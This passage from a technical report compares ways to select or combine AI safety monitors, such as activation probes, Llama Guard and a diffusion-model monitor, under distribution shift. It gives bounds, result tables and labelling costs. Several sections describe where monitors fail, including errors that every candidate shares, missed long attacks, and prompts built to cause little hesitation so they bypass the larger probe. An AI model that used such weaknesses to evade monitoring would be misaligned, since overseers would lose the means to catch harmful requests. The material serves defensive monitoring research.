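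$$R(\hat f) - R(f_q) \le 2\big[R(f^*) - R(f_q)\big] + C\,\log\tfrac1\delta\,\Big(\frac1n+\frac1m\Big),$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on the amount of data. As the data grow, the avoidable error is at most about twice that of the best combination.

The bound requires covariate shift and an upper limit on the importance weights, so the source must cover the target. It also leaves out error in estimating the weights. If the source contains no long prompts, this method, like importance-weighted validation, cannot account for them.

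Dinu and colleagues tested the method on text, images and sensor readings, but not on safety monitors. The table gives average target accuracy, in percent, for four of their seven datasets.

| Method | Product reviews | Sleep stages | Activities (UCI-HAR) | Activities (HHAR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select by Deep Embedded Validation | 76.4 | 66.0 | 76.5 | 72.2 |
| Select by importance-weighted validation | 77.2 | 70.0 | 77.4 | 74.6 |
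| Majority vote | 78.7 | 72.9 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| Weighted combination | 78.8 | 73.7 | 83.5 | 78.7 |
| Best single candidate | 78.1 | 71.2 | 85.0 | 78.4 |

The weighted combination beat both selection methods on all seven datasets. On three of the four datasets in the table, it also beat the best single candidate, which no selection method can do. A plain majority vote, which needs neither labels nor weights, was never more than 1.6 points behind the weighted combination and beat it on one dataset, so most of the gain over selection came from combining the candidates rather than from weighting them.

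### Errors that every candidate shares

If every candidate gives a long attack the same score as a particular harmless request, any weighted sum of their scores will also be the same for both. The plain attention probe and the mean-pooling probe of Kramár and colleagues both missed most long attacks, so an average of many such probes would probably miss most of them too. Averaging 100 seeds of one architecture, instead of picking the best, would reduce the effect of luck but wouldn't fix a weakness in the architecture. Candidates that pool tokens differently are more likely to make different mistakes.

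A majority vote also misses a new attack that only a few monitors detect. Raising an alarm whenever any monitor does would catch the attack, but would also let through every monitor's false alarms.

Dinu and colleagues' bound guarantees little when harmful requests are rare. If 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, a combination that scores every request as zero has a squared error of only 0.00001. With 100,000 source examples and 100,000 deployment examples, $1/n + 1/m$ is twice that, so unless $C$ is very small, the bound can't rule out a monitor that never raises an alarm.

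### Monitors that barely depend on their settings

If the best and worst settings differ in performance by at most $\Delta$ on the target, no selection rule can have regret above $\Delta$. A designer can therefore aim for a monitor that works about equally well over a wide range of settings.

*D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this for a monitor of diffusion language models, which start from a masked text and refine all of it over many steps instead of writing one token after another. The monitor applies a linear probe at each step and counts the step as hesitant if the score is within a margin $\tau$ of the probe's decision boundary. If more than $\lambda$ steps are hesitant, a larger probe decides. Otherwise, the monitor takes a majority vote over the steps.

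They trained the monitor on WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts that includes many adversarial ones, and tested it on ToxicChat, which contains real user prompts. For one model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, they tried a grid of values for $\tau$ and $\lambda$. The best and worst settings differed by 3.5 points of macro F1 with one type of larger probe and by 3.3 points with another, which uses attention.

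That difference is small, but a poor choice of $\tau$ and $\lambda$ could still cancel the monitor's whole lead over the other probes. The version with attention scored 75.3 in the main comparison, 3.1 points above the best of them. Liu and colleagues chose the settings for that comparison using labelled examples from the target dataset, which an operator facing an unknown shift would not have. The grid also did not vary the layer. Four layers gave F1 scores within about half a point of each other, but only in a single run without a shift.

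A monitor can be insensitive to its settings and still perform poorly. The version with attention scored 90.1 when its training data came from ToxicChat, about 15 points more than it scored after the shift. Llama Guard, a language model the researchers fine-tuned on WildGuardMix, scored 80.4 on ToxicChat. Its 5-point lead over the shifted attention version was larger than the spread of scores over the entire grid, so the type of monitor mattered more than $\tau$ and $\lambda$.

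A setting that makes little difference under one shift may also matter more under another. For example, the Gemini attention probes with and without sliding windows had nearly the same error on short prompts but very different miss rates on long attacks. For the diffusion-model monitor, Liu and colleagues warn that an attacker could write prompts that cause little hesitation and so never reach the larger probe. The value of $\lambda$ might matter a great deal against such attacks.

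### Costs, and which methods suit rare harms

If a reviewer needs three minutes per conversation, labelling the 200 disputed requests takes 10 hours, and labelling all 100,000 would take 5,000 hours. The methods also differ in how much computation they need before and after deployment.

| Method | Deployment labels | Computation before deployment | Computation in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label disputes between two finalists | All disputes, or a random sample | Run both monitors on a sample of traffic | One monitor |
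| CODA | Often fewer than 100 | Run every candidate on the sample | One monitor |
| Active testing | About a quarter to half as many as random labelling in image tests | Run the monitor and a surrogate | One monitor |
| Majority vote | None | Train the candidates | Every candidate |
| Weighted combination | None | Also estimate importance weights and coefficients | Every candidate |
| Insensitive design | None to choose settings, if the response stays flat | Test the settings on labelled shifts | One monitor |

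Running every candidate takes little computation when they are all activation probes. If several linear probes read the same layer with mean pooling, averaging their raw scores is equivalent to using one linear probe with averaged weights, so the combination takes no more computation than a single probe. Running ten prompted language models would take ten times as much computation as running one. Llama Guard also needs a separate model call for every request. The diffusion-model monitor avoids that call and is expected to have under a million parameters, compared with Llama Guard's 1.1 billion.

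For rare harms, the most suitable of these methods is to label the requests on which a few finalists disagree. This method counts misses and false alarms separately, so the operator can weigh them by severity, and it doesn't assume balanced classes. The operator could first narrow the candidates using labelled attacks and the share of ordinary traffic that each one flags. To look for harms that all the finalists miss, the operator can search the requests they pass with a different type of monitor, and label a random sample of the rest. CODA is a riskier choice until someone has tested it with very rare harms and with a score that counts misses separately.
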